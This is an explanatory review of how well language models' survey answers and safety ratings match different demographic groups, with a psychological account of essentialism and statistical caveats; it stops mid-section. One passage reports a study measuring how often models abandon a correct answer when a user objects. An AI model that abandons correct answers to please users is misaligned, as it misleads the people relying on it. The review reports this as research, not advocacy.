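# Demographic variation in language model alignment and the risk of essentialising group identities

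## Alignment, social categories and essentialism

Demographic variation in language model alignment means that AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude fit some groups of people better than others. A model's answers may be closer to the opinions of graduates than to those of people who left school early, or its advice may change when a user's name suggests a particular ethnicity. Researchers study this by sorting people into categories, such as race, gender, age, education, religion and country, and comparing the results. This sorting can lead people who read the research, or build products on it, to believe that all members of a category share a fixed nature, which psychologists call essentialism.

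### How developers make a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to text, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Given the text so far, the model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, adds one of them to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Developers set those probabilities in stages. The first is pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. Anthropic lists the data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by software. Pretraining gives a model its knowledge and fluency, along with the outlook of the people who wrote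 the text. Some people wrote none of it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, put the share of the world's population that has never used the internet at 37%. Their views reach the training text only when somebody else writes them down.

A pretrained language model continues text, which is a different skill from answering questions well. Developers therefore train it further on examples of questions with good answers. They then use preference training, in which people compare or rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices. The reward model scores each new answer, and developers adjust the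 language model so that its answers score highly. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such preference data as a proxy. Nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use a record of people's choices instead, and that record depends on who made the choices.

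### Two senses of alignment

Alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should say what they want to align, and with what. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find several incompatible accounts in the literature. In the simplest, an AI system is aligned "if it does that which we want it to do". A model that follows instructions and avoids false or useless answers is aligned in this sense. Jha and colleagues also describe a use concerning harm to society, and another concerning future systems that pursue goals hostile to humans. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in this last sense, well before anyone applied it to opinion surveys.

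In most research on demographic groups, a model is considered aligned with a person or group when its answers to questions about values match theirs. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, distinguish this approach from the one that grew out of preference training. Researchers usually give a model the questions from a public opinion survey and compute an alignment score, which measures how closely its answers match those of the human respondents. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), who did this with American polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, stress that the score depends on whom the model is compared with. A higher score is undesirable when it means matching racist views, and sometimes it is impossible, since no single set of answers on abortion can match both Democrats and Republicans.

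A model can easily be aligned with a user in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose a user who supports the death penalty asks for the best arguments against it, and the model gives a clear and accurate list. It has done what the user wanted. If a researcher then gives the same model a survey question on whether the death penalty should exist, and it picks "no", its answer differs from the user's view. A group may therefore be content with the help it gets from a model whose survey answers match its own poorly.

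The two are causally linked, because preference training is one of the things that changes a model's stated opinions, as Wightman and colleagues point out. But evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a digital assistant that refuses a student's request for an extension after a family emergency. The assistant had relevant precedents, since its owner had refused such requests before, but the owner would have granted this one. Past choices are evidence of what somebody values, but they can still lead to a wrong prediction in a new case.

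*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. Hegemann and colleagues report that 79% of the papers in that review neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in their place.

### What a demographic category is

A demographic category is a class into which a study sorts people. Sometimes people report their own category, as when respondents to the European Social Survey, a long-running survey of values and opinions, say whether they feel part of their country's ethnic majority. Sometimes the researcher assigns it, as when Wightman and colleagues derived respondents' immigration background from the countries where they and their parents were born. And sometimes a person or a model infers it from a name, a dialect or a remark.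 Wang and colleagues chose to study race and gender because names often reveal them, and age and disability partly because names rarely do.

A researcher's rule and a person's own sense of identity can place the same person in different groups. Someone with two foreign-born parents may count as having an immigrant background under the rule but feel entirely part of the majority. Social psychologists have long distinguished the criteria that outsiders impose on a group from the ones its members use. *Lay Theories of Essentialism* (Demoulin, Leyens and Yzerbyt, 2006) traces this distinction to Henri Tajfel.

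Practical limits also shape the categories. The European Social Survey offers "other" as an answer on gender, but so few respondents chose it that Wightman and colleagues left it out. Wang and colleagues could study only groups they could recruit in sufficient numbers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. When a group is missing from a table of results, it is most likely because there were too few respondents, so its absence is not evidence that models serve the group well.

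### Essentialism as a belief

Gelman, in *Childhood Essentialism*, defines psychological essentialism as the intuitive belief that certain categories have an underlying reality beyond surface appearances. The term describes how people think and does not imply that the categories really have such a reality. In one indirect test, psychologists tell a child about a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit, then ask whether it will prefer carrots or a banana. By the age of four or five, children tend to choose carrots, as though something the rabbit was born with determined its preference. Gelman calls the essence a placeholder because people assume that an internal cause exists without specifying what it is.

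The essentialist intuition is mostly harmless when applied to rabbits but misleading when applied to people. Gelman cites research in which most Americans agreed that two people of the same race will always be more genetically similar than two people of different races. This is false because there is as much genetic variation within racial categories as between them.

People can also essentialise a group's physical traits without essentialising its character or behaviour. *When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority* (Gill and Mendes, 2016) describes interviews in which an anthropologist asked Mongols about a child of Kazakh parents who grows up in a Mongol family. Nearly everyone said that the child would be a Kazakh and would look like one. Many expected the child to act like a Mongol, while others thought it would behave like a Kazakh without ever having met one. In their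 own study of 248 African Americans' beliefs about White people, Gill and Mendes found that only the belief in inherited character and behaviour predicted negative attitudes. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the belief or the attitudes came first. The belief in inherited character is the one that matters for research on values, because opinions are psychological rather than physical.

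The standard account of these beliefs comes from *Essentialist beliefs about social categories* (Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst, 2000). Participants rated forty social categories, including vegetarians, Asians, old people and Catholics, on nine elements of essentialism drawn from philosophy and the social sciences. Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together, revealed two independent dimensions.

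- *Natural kinds.* Participants saw some categories as having a natural basis, sharp boundaries and features that every member must have. Membership in them seemed impossible to change, and the categories themselves seemed stable over time.
- *Coherent entities.* Participants saw other categories as uniform. Knowing that somebody belonged seemed to tell them a great deal about the person, and the members seemed to share an underlying core. Psychologists call this quality entitativity.

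Because the dimensions are independent, a category can rank high on one and low on the other. Demoulin and colleagues report that in these ratings gender, race and ethnicity looked like natural kinds, while religious groups, political groups and sexual orientations looked like coherent entities. They explain this by proposing that people sort groups by whether members can choose to join or leave. In their own data, perceived control over membership changed how natural or coherent a group seemed, but had no direct effect on how much people essentialised it. People are therefore no less likely to essentialise a chosen category, such as a political party, than one that members are born into.

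Gill and Mendes do not accept the second dimension. They side with the psychologist David Hamilton, who argues that seeing a group as uniform is different from seeing it as having an essence. Members may be alike because they grew up in similar circumstances or made similar choices. His objection is particularly strong for language models. If a model produces nearly the same answer for every member of a religion, its output presents the religion as uniform. Showing that the output also presents members as sharing a fixed nature requires further evidence, such as text that explains their views by what kind of people they are. If "essentialism" refers only to the belief in a fixed underlying nature, as Hamilton uses it, researchers can check for each fault separately.

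### Averages, individuals and explanations

A survey that finds a gap between two groups supports only a claim about averages. Readers easily go much further and conclude that group membership predicts what an individual thinks, or even that it explains what the individual thinks because members share an underlying nature.

Suppose that 60% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement, in a survey of a thousand people from each group. The gap is about four and a half times its standard error, so chance would very rarely produce it, and the groups differ on average. But group membership has little effect on whether two people agree. If one person is picked at random from each group, the chance that they give the same answer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%. If both come from group A, it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, which is only two percentage points higher.

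Knowing which group people belong to does not make guesses about their answers more accurate in this example. Someone who guesses "agrees" every time will be right for 55% of people. Someone who knows each person's group can be right for at most 60% of group A and 50% of group B, which also averages 55%. About 1% of the variation in answers lies between the groups, and the other 99% is within-group variation, the differences among people in the same category.

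The same ten-point gap can matter a great deal across many users. If the statement were "the assistant solved my problem" and each group had a million users, 100,000 more people in group B would have gone without a solution. A gap may therefore be a good reason to fix a product, even though it is a very poor basis for guessing about an individual user.

Inferring an individual's view from a group average is the ecological fallacy, and the inference can be wrong for every member of the group. If half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5, the average is 3. A model that answers 3 on the group's behalf matches the average exactly but is two points off for every member. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point about research on models' values in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, where they note that a model can closely match group averages and still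 be wrong about every individual.

Real categories often predict more than the invented ones do, especially in combination. Wightman and colleagues tried to predict the alignment scores of some 50,000 Europeans from their country and fifteen attributes, including education, income, religion and age. Depending on the model, the full set explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, which is substantial but leaves more than half unexplained in every case. The scores measured each person's closeness to a model, averaged over dozens of questions, so these figures do not indicate how well the attributes predict a person's answer to any one question. Survey researchers disagree about how much weight nationality deserves. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who report that values vary much more within countries than between them, and a reply by Akaliyski and colleagues, who defend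 nations as strong cultural units.

Explanation needs evidence of another kind. Return to the 60% and the 50%, and suppose that age accounts for everything.

| | Older members | Younger members | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | two thirds of the group; 70% agree | one third of the group; 40% agree | 60% |
| Group B | one third of the group; 70% agree | two thirds of the group; 40% agree | 50% |

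Members of A and B who are the same age agree at exactly the same rate. The ten-point gap between the groups is real, but it comes entirely from their different mixes of ages.

Social composition does not always explain the differences between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted their national samples so that every country had roughly the same social composition, the differences barely shrank. The remaining differences are not evidence of a shared nature, because people in one country also share laws, schools and news media, which the study did not measure. One result suggests that these shared conditions matter. When Wightman and colleagues kept only 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less of the variation for most of the models. They suggest that the broader questions pick up a country's political climate and media landscape.

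### Two questions about language models

Researchers have good reason to ask for whom language models work less well. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) collects findings that models tend to match Western values more closely than others, and that within the United States the match varies with education, religion and socioeconomic status. Researchers also ask whether studying people by category is itself harmful. Wang and colleagues describe essentialising as treating identities as "rigid and innate", and warn that it can make the differences between groups seem larger and more inherent than they are. Experiments on how people come to hold such beliefs give some support to this concern, and researchers disagree about whether it is reason enough to avoid the categories.

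Both questions depend on what a model does with information about identity, which it can receive in several forms. A demographic cue is anything in a prompt that suggests the user's group, such as a name, a dialect, earlier conversation or a stated label. A demographic profile is a list of the user's attributes, such as "age: 45, education: Bachelor's", that a developer gives the model so that it adapts its answers to that user. In persona prompting, someone tells the model to answer as if it were a member of a stated group.

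*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple case to show why the three tasks in its title need separate treatment. A model might be told that its user is a 20-year-old woman in the United States, who then asks whether she is old enough to drive. It might instead be instructed to play such a woman and asked the same question, or asked directly whether a woman of that age may drive there. The answer should be the same each time because the question is factual. That reason no longer applies if the question is about the importance of religion. A guess about what most young American women think might be a fair response to a request for a forecast, but presumptuous when a user has only mentioned her age.

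## Whose stated values models match in surveys

In the basic survey comparison, the model gives one set of answers without any information about the respondents. Researchers match its answers to the survey's numbered options and measure how far they are from those of each respondent or group.

### American groups and countries in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues set the pattern for this research by putting 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The questions came from fifteen polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, they recorded the probability of each answer letter (A, B, C or D) being the model's next token. They treated these probabilities as the model's spread of opinion and compared them with the spread of answers among all respondents and within each of 60 demographic groups.

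Santurkar and colleagues compared answers using the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting along the scale needed to turn one spread of answers into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale that runs down to "not at all". A model that always picks the second option is one step away, and a model that always picks the last is three steps away. Under a measure that ignored the order of the options, the two models would be equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues divided each distance by the largest possible one, which is the number of options minus one, and subtracted the result from 1, so the first model would score 0.67 on this question and the second 0. They then averaged the scores over all questions.

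All 60 groups were closer to overall American opinion than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The models' similarity to different groups varied less. For text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's preference-trained models, the similarity score was 0.692 for people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.708 for those with $100,000 or more, and 0.661 for very conservative respondents and 0.721 for liberals. Every model had low scores for people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

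A model can score low for a group either because it favours an option that few people in the group choose or because it favours the group's most popular option far too strongly. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while members of every real group disagree with one another. Santurkar and colleagues found that it came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the range of opinion within those groups.

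Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied the same idea to countries. They gave one Anthropic model 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This model was also far more one-sided than any population. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

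Durmus and colleagues used a different measure, one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two sets of probabilities option by option, without regard to the options' order. An alignment score of 0.7 in one study therefore doesn't mean the same as 0.7 in the other, and only the patterns found within each study can be compared across the two.

### Models on world value surveys

Several later studies place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasising survival to emphasising self-expression. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which five GPT models were all near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas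 in Large Language Models*, found an open model from OpenAI in the secular, self-expressive corner when they gave it no character to play. The prompt's wording also affects where models fall on the map. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models told to answer as a "typical person" fell among the Catholic European countries.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) made the widest recent comparison of countries in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They compared models' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 66 countries. They used the score of Santurkar and colleagues, but had each model write out a percentage for every option instead of reading its token probabilities. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 with the United States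 and 0.895 with Chile, but 0.786 with Egypt and 0.788 with Myanmar. Its match with China was unremarkable, and its ranking of countries resembled GPT-4's.

Other studies also find that the country where a model was developed poorly predicts its answers. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede and compared their answers with those of six countries. Five models were closest to the United States, and the two from DeepSeek were further from China than from any of the other five countries. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese and American models both tended to rate care for others highly on a moral questionnaire.

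The Hofstede results need some caution because they cover only six countries. "Closest to the United States" means closer than to China, France, India, Iran or Japan, and a model might well be closer still to Canada. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, which is evidence against a uniform Western lean.

### Fifty thousand Europeans

These country studies average over everyone in a country, so they cannot show whether a model's answers are closer to some residents than to others. Wightman and colleagues instead compared models with individuals. They used the 2023–24 wave of the European Social Survey, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, and grouped them by country and by 15 social variables. They chose this survey partly because models may have memorised the questions and published results of the more famous World Values Survey.

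They selected 47 questions on trust, politics, climate change, gender equality, gay rights and personal values, and put each one 20 times to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. (One of the ten is a second run of Mistral Medium 3.5 with a different amount of reasoning.) The most frequent of the 20 replies counted as the model's answer. For each person and each question, the alignment score is

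alignment score = 1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's ÷ number of options)

and the person's overall score is the average over all questions.

Two of the questions illustrate the scoring. The first is whether most people can be trusted, on a scale from 0 to 10, which has eleven options. If the person answers 3 and the model 7, they are four steps apart, and the score is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. The second is whether the government should reduce differences in income, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the person answers 2 and the model 1, the score is 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. The person's average is then 0.72. The formula of Santurkar and colleagues divides by one less than the number of options, so the same answers would score 0.60 and 0.75, an average of 0.68.

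Average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. Because the ten models differed so much, Wightman and colleagues measured how far each group lay above or below each model's own average, then averaged these deviations across the models. Multiplying a gap in the score by the number of options converts it to steps on a scale, which are easier to picture.

| Comparison | Gap in score | Steps on an 11-option scale | Steps on a 5-option scale |
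|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden above Bulgaria (highest and lowest countries) | 0.0896 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Protestants above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| People most comfortable on their household income above those struggling most | 0.0385 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Muslims below the average respondent | 0.035 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Women above men | 0.0095 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

On five-option questions, the income gap is equivalent to one extra step of disagreement on about one question in five, and the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria to one extra step on nearly half the questions. These differences are modest for any single answer, and the one between women and men would be too small to notice in practice. But they are too consistent to be sampling error, and they mostly run in the same direction. Better-educated people, those in higher-status occupations and those who grew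 up without financial difficulties all scored higher. Unemployed people, religious people and those who do not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored lower.

Privilege alone does not explain some of the results. People living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than people in big cities. People who spent the least time online and those who spent the most both scored above average, although the first group presumably wrote little of the text that models learn from. Some models were closer to older people and others to younger people.

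Wightman and colleagues suspect that much of the religious gap comes from conservative views. Several questions concern gender equality and gay rights, and most models refuse to answer these or answer in favour of equal rights. If so, the "Muslim" result in the table partly reflects disagreement on a handful of topics, and a survey with more questions on topics such as helping others might produce a smaller gap. The table also cannot separate religion from country. Bulgaria is poorer than Sweden and largely Orthodox, so three of the table's rows may partly describe the same difference.

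### Country and social position

To separate the two, Wightman and colleagues estimated what the country averages would be if every country had the same mix of people. For example, if half of one country's respondents have degrees, compared with a third across Europe, each graduate in that country should count for less and each non-graduate for more. With 15 variables this is too complicated to do by hand, so they trained a statistical model to predict each respondent's country from their social attributes. They then gave more weight to respondents who were unusual for their country, a method called inverse propensity weighting.

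Reweighting hardly reduced the spread of the country averages. Their standard deviation went from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5, and the largest fall, for Mistral Large, was from 0.0168 to 0.0143. The test covers only the attributes in the survey, and the reweighted samples still differed somewhat, especially in religion. Even so, for composition alone to explain the differences between countries, some characteristic not recorded in the survey would need to have a strong effect.

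In a second analysis, Wightman and colleagues measured how well country and social attributes predict a person's alignment score. They fitted statistical models to nine tenths of the respondents, predicted the scores of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every tenth. Country alone explained from 7.3% of the variation in scores (for Mistral Large) to 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6). For every language model, country explained about as much as all 15 social variables combined, or more. Country and the social variables together predicted scores much better than either did alone, so they carry different information.

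They also compared simple models, which add up the effect of each attribute, with more flexible ones that can treat particular combinations separately. The flexible models did only slightly better. Education or income therefore seems to shift the score in much the same way across Europe, and there is little sign of large groups, defined by several attributes, whose scores differ from what the separate effects predict.

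The 21 personal-value questions come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each describes an imaginary person who thinks it is important, for example, to be rich or to follow traditions, and respondents say how much that person is like them. Country explained much less on these questions for most models. The drop was sharp for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to the social variables. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, for which country remained a much better predictor than the social variables.

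Neither the 21 items nor the full set of questions gives the "true" importance of country. Two people who both say that caring for nature matters to them may disagree completely about climate policy. They would look similar on the 21 items but different on the full set.

These percentages describe variation in the alignment score, which measures only the distance between a person's answers and a model's. They don't show how much a country shapes its residents' values. If a model answers 3 on a five-option question, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 both score 0.6, although their views are opposite. The percentages also differ between the two language models (7.3% and 27.8%), even though the respondents and their answers were identical. If they measured the influence of country on people's values, they would be equal. So the analysis cannot settle the dispute among survey researchers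 over whether values differ more within countries or between them.

### Refusals, formats and midpoints

Several features of the method could create or hide gaps. One is that models do not answer every question. The refusal rate, which includes invalid answers, ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions because at least one model failed to answer them in all 20 attempts. These included questions about left-right political position and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Groups that differ mainly on such topics may be further apart than the scores indicate.

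Models also change their answers from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek V4 gave the same answer all 20 times on only 15% of the questions. To see whether this mattered, Wightman and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the recorded answers and recalculated the results. A model's overall score moved noticeably, but the gaps between groups stayed much the same. This is good evidence for the gaps, and a reason not to read much into one model scoring 0.61 and another 0.58.

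The European comparisons did not vary the wording or layout of the questions, which can matter a great deal. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. But Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and option orders, and their main results held. Nobody has done this check for the European gaps.

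The way researchers extract an answer can matter as much as the layout. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested four small open models with a measure that puts the United States and Britain 0.009 apart and Germany and Iran 0.069 apart. When one Mistral model reasoned before answering and sampled from its likely replies, as chatbots normally do, it was 0.022 from American respondents. When it instead took the most probable token at every step, the distance on the same questions was 0.188, nearly three times the distance between Germany and Iran.

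The first setup gave the closest match on individual questions, but it poorly reproduced the links between people's answers. People who want a larger role for religion, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický found that the pattern of such links in the Mistral model's answers differed more from the American pattern than any two of the countries differed from each other. A model can therefore match a population on individual questions and still combine the answers in ways that people in that population rarely do.

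Models' cautious answers cause a more systematic problem. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), people chose an end of the scale in 27% of their answers, while GPT-5.4 mini did so in 2.4%. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale.

The European score favours models that choose middle answers. Suppose equal numbers of people choose each of five options. A model that always answers 3 is on average 1.2 steps from people's answers and scores 0.76, while one that always answers 5 is on average two steps away and scores 0.60. The difference of 0.16 is about as large as the whole range among the ten models. Wightman and colleagues noticed that Mistral Large and the Claude Opus models, which had the three highest average scores, tended to choose middle answers. These models may therefore appear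 closer to Europeans partly because they avoid taking sides.

A model's habit of choosing middle answers could also produce gaps between groups, because it will lower the model's score with people who like to answer "strongly agree". To test this, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint. Its scores differed between groups, but not in the pattern they had found with real models. They conclude that answering style may contribute to the scores of some groups but does not explain the main results.

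### Languages and meanings

Wightman and colleagues asked every question in English, although few of the respondents would have answered in it. A Bulgarian user who writes in Bulgarian might get answers closer to Bulgarian opinion. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found no such effect when they translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. When they asked in Russian, their model's answers were still closer to American than to Russian opinion. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) had models play Egyptian respondents. Arabic prompts improved the match with Egyptians' own answers for GPT-3.5 but worsened it for Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English.

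Newer models' answers depend more on the language of the questions. Liu and colleagues used the survey's own translations in eight languages, and the match with the corresponding country improved in more than 82% of their tests. Averaged over their models, the score with China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, and the score with Germany rose from 0.841 in English to 0.861 in German. English-only studies therefore probably understate how well models match people who use them in other languages. But the gains look too small to remove the differences between countries. DeepSeek-R1's score with China rose from 0.817 to 0.850, still well below its 0.897 with the United States.

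Even when the translation is perfect, a question about obedience in children or trust in other people may also mean different things to human respondents in two countries. Survey researchers need what they call measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answer wherever they live. Without it, a gap between two countries may come from how people understand the question. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who found that values in the World Values Survey are hard to compare outside rich post-industrial democracies. This is a serious problem for rankings that put the United States at the top and Egypt or Myanmar at the bottom.

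The evidence that questions mean the same thing in different countries is stronger for the European Social Survey, but the supporting studies that Wightman and colleagues cite concern the Schwartz questionnaire. For most models, country mattered least on those questions. The larger country differences come from the full set of questions, for which that evidence is weaker.

### Stated values and behaviour

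Users usually ask a chatbot for things like help with a letter to a landlord or advice about a quarrel with a sister, and rarely ask it to place itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a model's survey answers carry over to its replies to everyday requests, but they pointed to some early signs that the liberal lean also appears in other settings.

Most of the later evidence is discouraging. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values that models stated with the actions they chose in described situations. The agreement rate was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and reached 0.653 for the best model, GPT-4o mini. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked models to predict their own conduct, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected,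 and then measured what the models did. The predictions were almost uncorrelated with the conduct (0.04). The study tested predictions about conduct rather than opinions on social questions, so it bears on the surveys only indirectly.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) is closest to the European study because it uses the same 21 Schwartz items. It compares models' answers to those items with their responses to 104 real queries, from everyday requests to personal dilemmas, and concludes that the questionnaires give a misleading picture of how models behave.

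The European gaps are therefore best read as differences in how often people choose the same survey options as a model. They may also affect the advice a model gives, but the survey cannot show that Muslims or Bulgarians get less useful answers, because it did not record how its 50,116 respondents used models or what they thought of the replies.

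## How people from different groups rate model answers

In rating studies, researchers recruit people whose backgrounds they know, show them chatbot conversations or other short texts, and ask how safe, offensive or good each one is. They then test how much the ratings vary by group. Some also give a language model the same task and check which group's ratings are closest to the model's.

Developers use people's ratings of model answers to train models and to decide which replies are too harmful, so it matters who the raters are and what they rate. If women rate one set of conversations and men another, a gap between their average ratings may come from differences in the conversations. Having everyone rate the same items avoids this, but then nobody rates the conversations they would have had themselves. Of the two datasets that set the pattern for this research, one had people rate the same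 items and the other had them rate their own conversations.

### PRISM and DICES

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. The British and American samples roughly matched the census, and 33 smaller national studies covered other parts of the world. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations on topics of their choice: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with their favourite. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

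People's backgrounds had some influence on what they discussed. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. But only 11% of the links Kirk and colleagues tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, and most clusters of similar opening messages came from a mix of people about as diverse as a random sample.

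The ranking of models also changed with the raters. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven among those in Asia. These shifts are weak evidence of regional tastes, because the rankings also varied a great deal when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, and the top ten models were nearly tied.

In their last experiment, small panels each picked one model for everyone. Panels of 100 White Americans tended to pick models that suited the American sample well on average but suited its non-White members less well than the models a representative panel picked. No choice pleased most people, and even the most popular model won only 45% of the opening rounds it took part in, against at most three rivals.

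People also differ in what they say they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that gender, education and cultural region were the characteristics most consistently linked to people's requests. Respondents from Germanic Europe, for instance, asked for prudence more often. The researchers had no explanation for several of the other regional differences.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations and raters from India and the United States. In the other, more balanced part, 104 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, whereas most rating projects use three to five people per item. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters in each of three age groups. Raters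 answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe.

About 60% of the ratings in the 350-conversation part were "safe" and 33% were "unsafe". The majority of raters disagreed with the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe.

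*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) opens with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. This is plausible, but a gap this large between groups this small would arise by chance about once in fifty comparisons, so chance alone could produce several such gaps among the 350 conversations they had to choose from.

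Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender made a clear difference by itself, but some combinations of the two did. The odds of an unsafe rating were about half as high for East Asian women as for White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find a problem. There were only 24 East Asian raters of either sex, so a few people's habits could have a large effect on the estimate for East Asian women. The largest differences were between the three phases of data collection, which used different raters and, in the last phase, different conversations.

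### Difficulty, sensitivity and agreement

Research on which raters a model agrees with has similar problems. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, tested nine models on POPQUORN, a collection of offensiveness and politeness ratings by Americans. Most models' ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Asian or Black raters. On another dataset, other researchers found that GPT-4's hate speech ratings were closest to those of Asian Americans.

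Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, checked which of these patterns hold up across datasets. They combined five datasets containing 219,359 ratings of how offensive or hateful online posts are. They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same questions, without giving them any information about the raters. For each post, they averaged the ratings within each group and measured how strongly these averages correlated with each model's ratings.

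In all five datasets, both models agreed less with Black raters than with White raters. For GPT-4o mini, the gap in correlation ranged from 0.05 (0.42 against 0.47) to 0.25 (0.42 against 0.67). No other difference appeared in every dataset. The models agreed more with women in four datasets and more with men in the fifth. They agreed more with White than with Hispanic raters in two datasets, and slightly more with Hispanic raters in a third.

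Even the consistent gap may be partly due to group size. White people made up 62% to 83% of the raters, so the White average for a post usually covers more people than the Black average. An average of one or two ratings is noisy, so a model will correlate less well with it even if the model treats both groups alike.

Alipour and colleagues examined three other confounders, factors that differ between the groups in a dataset and affect the result but are not part of group membership.

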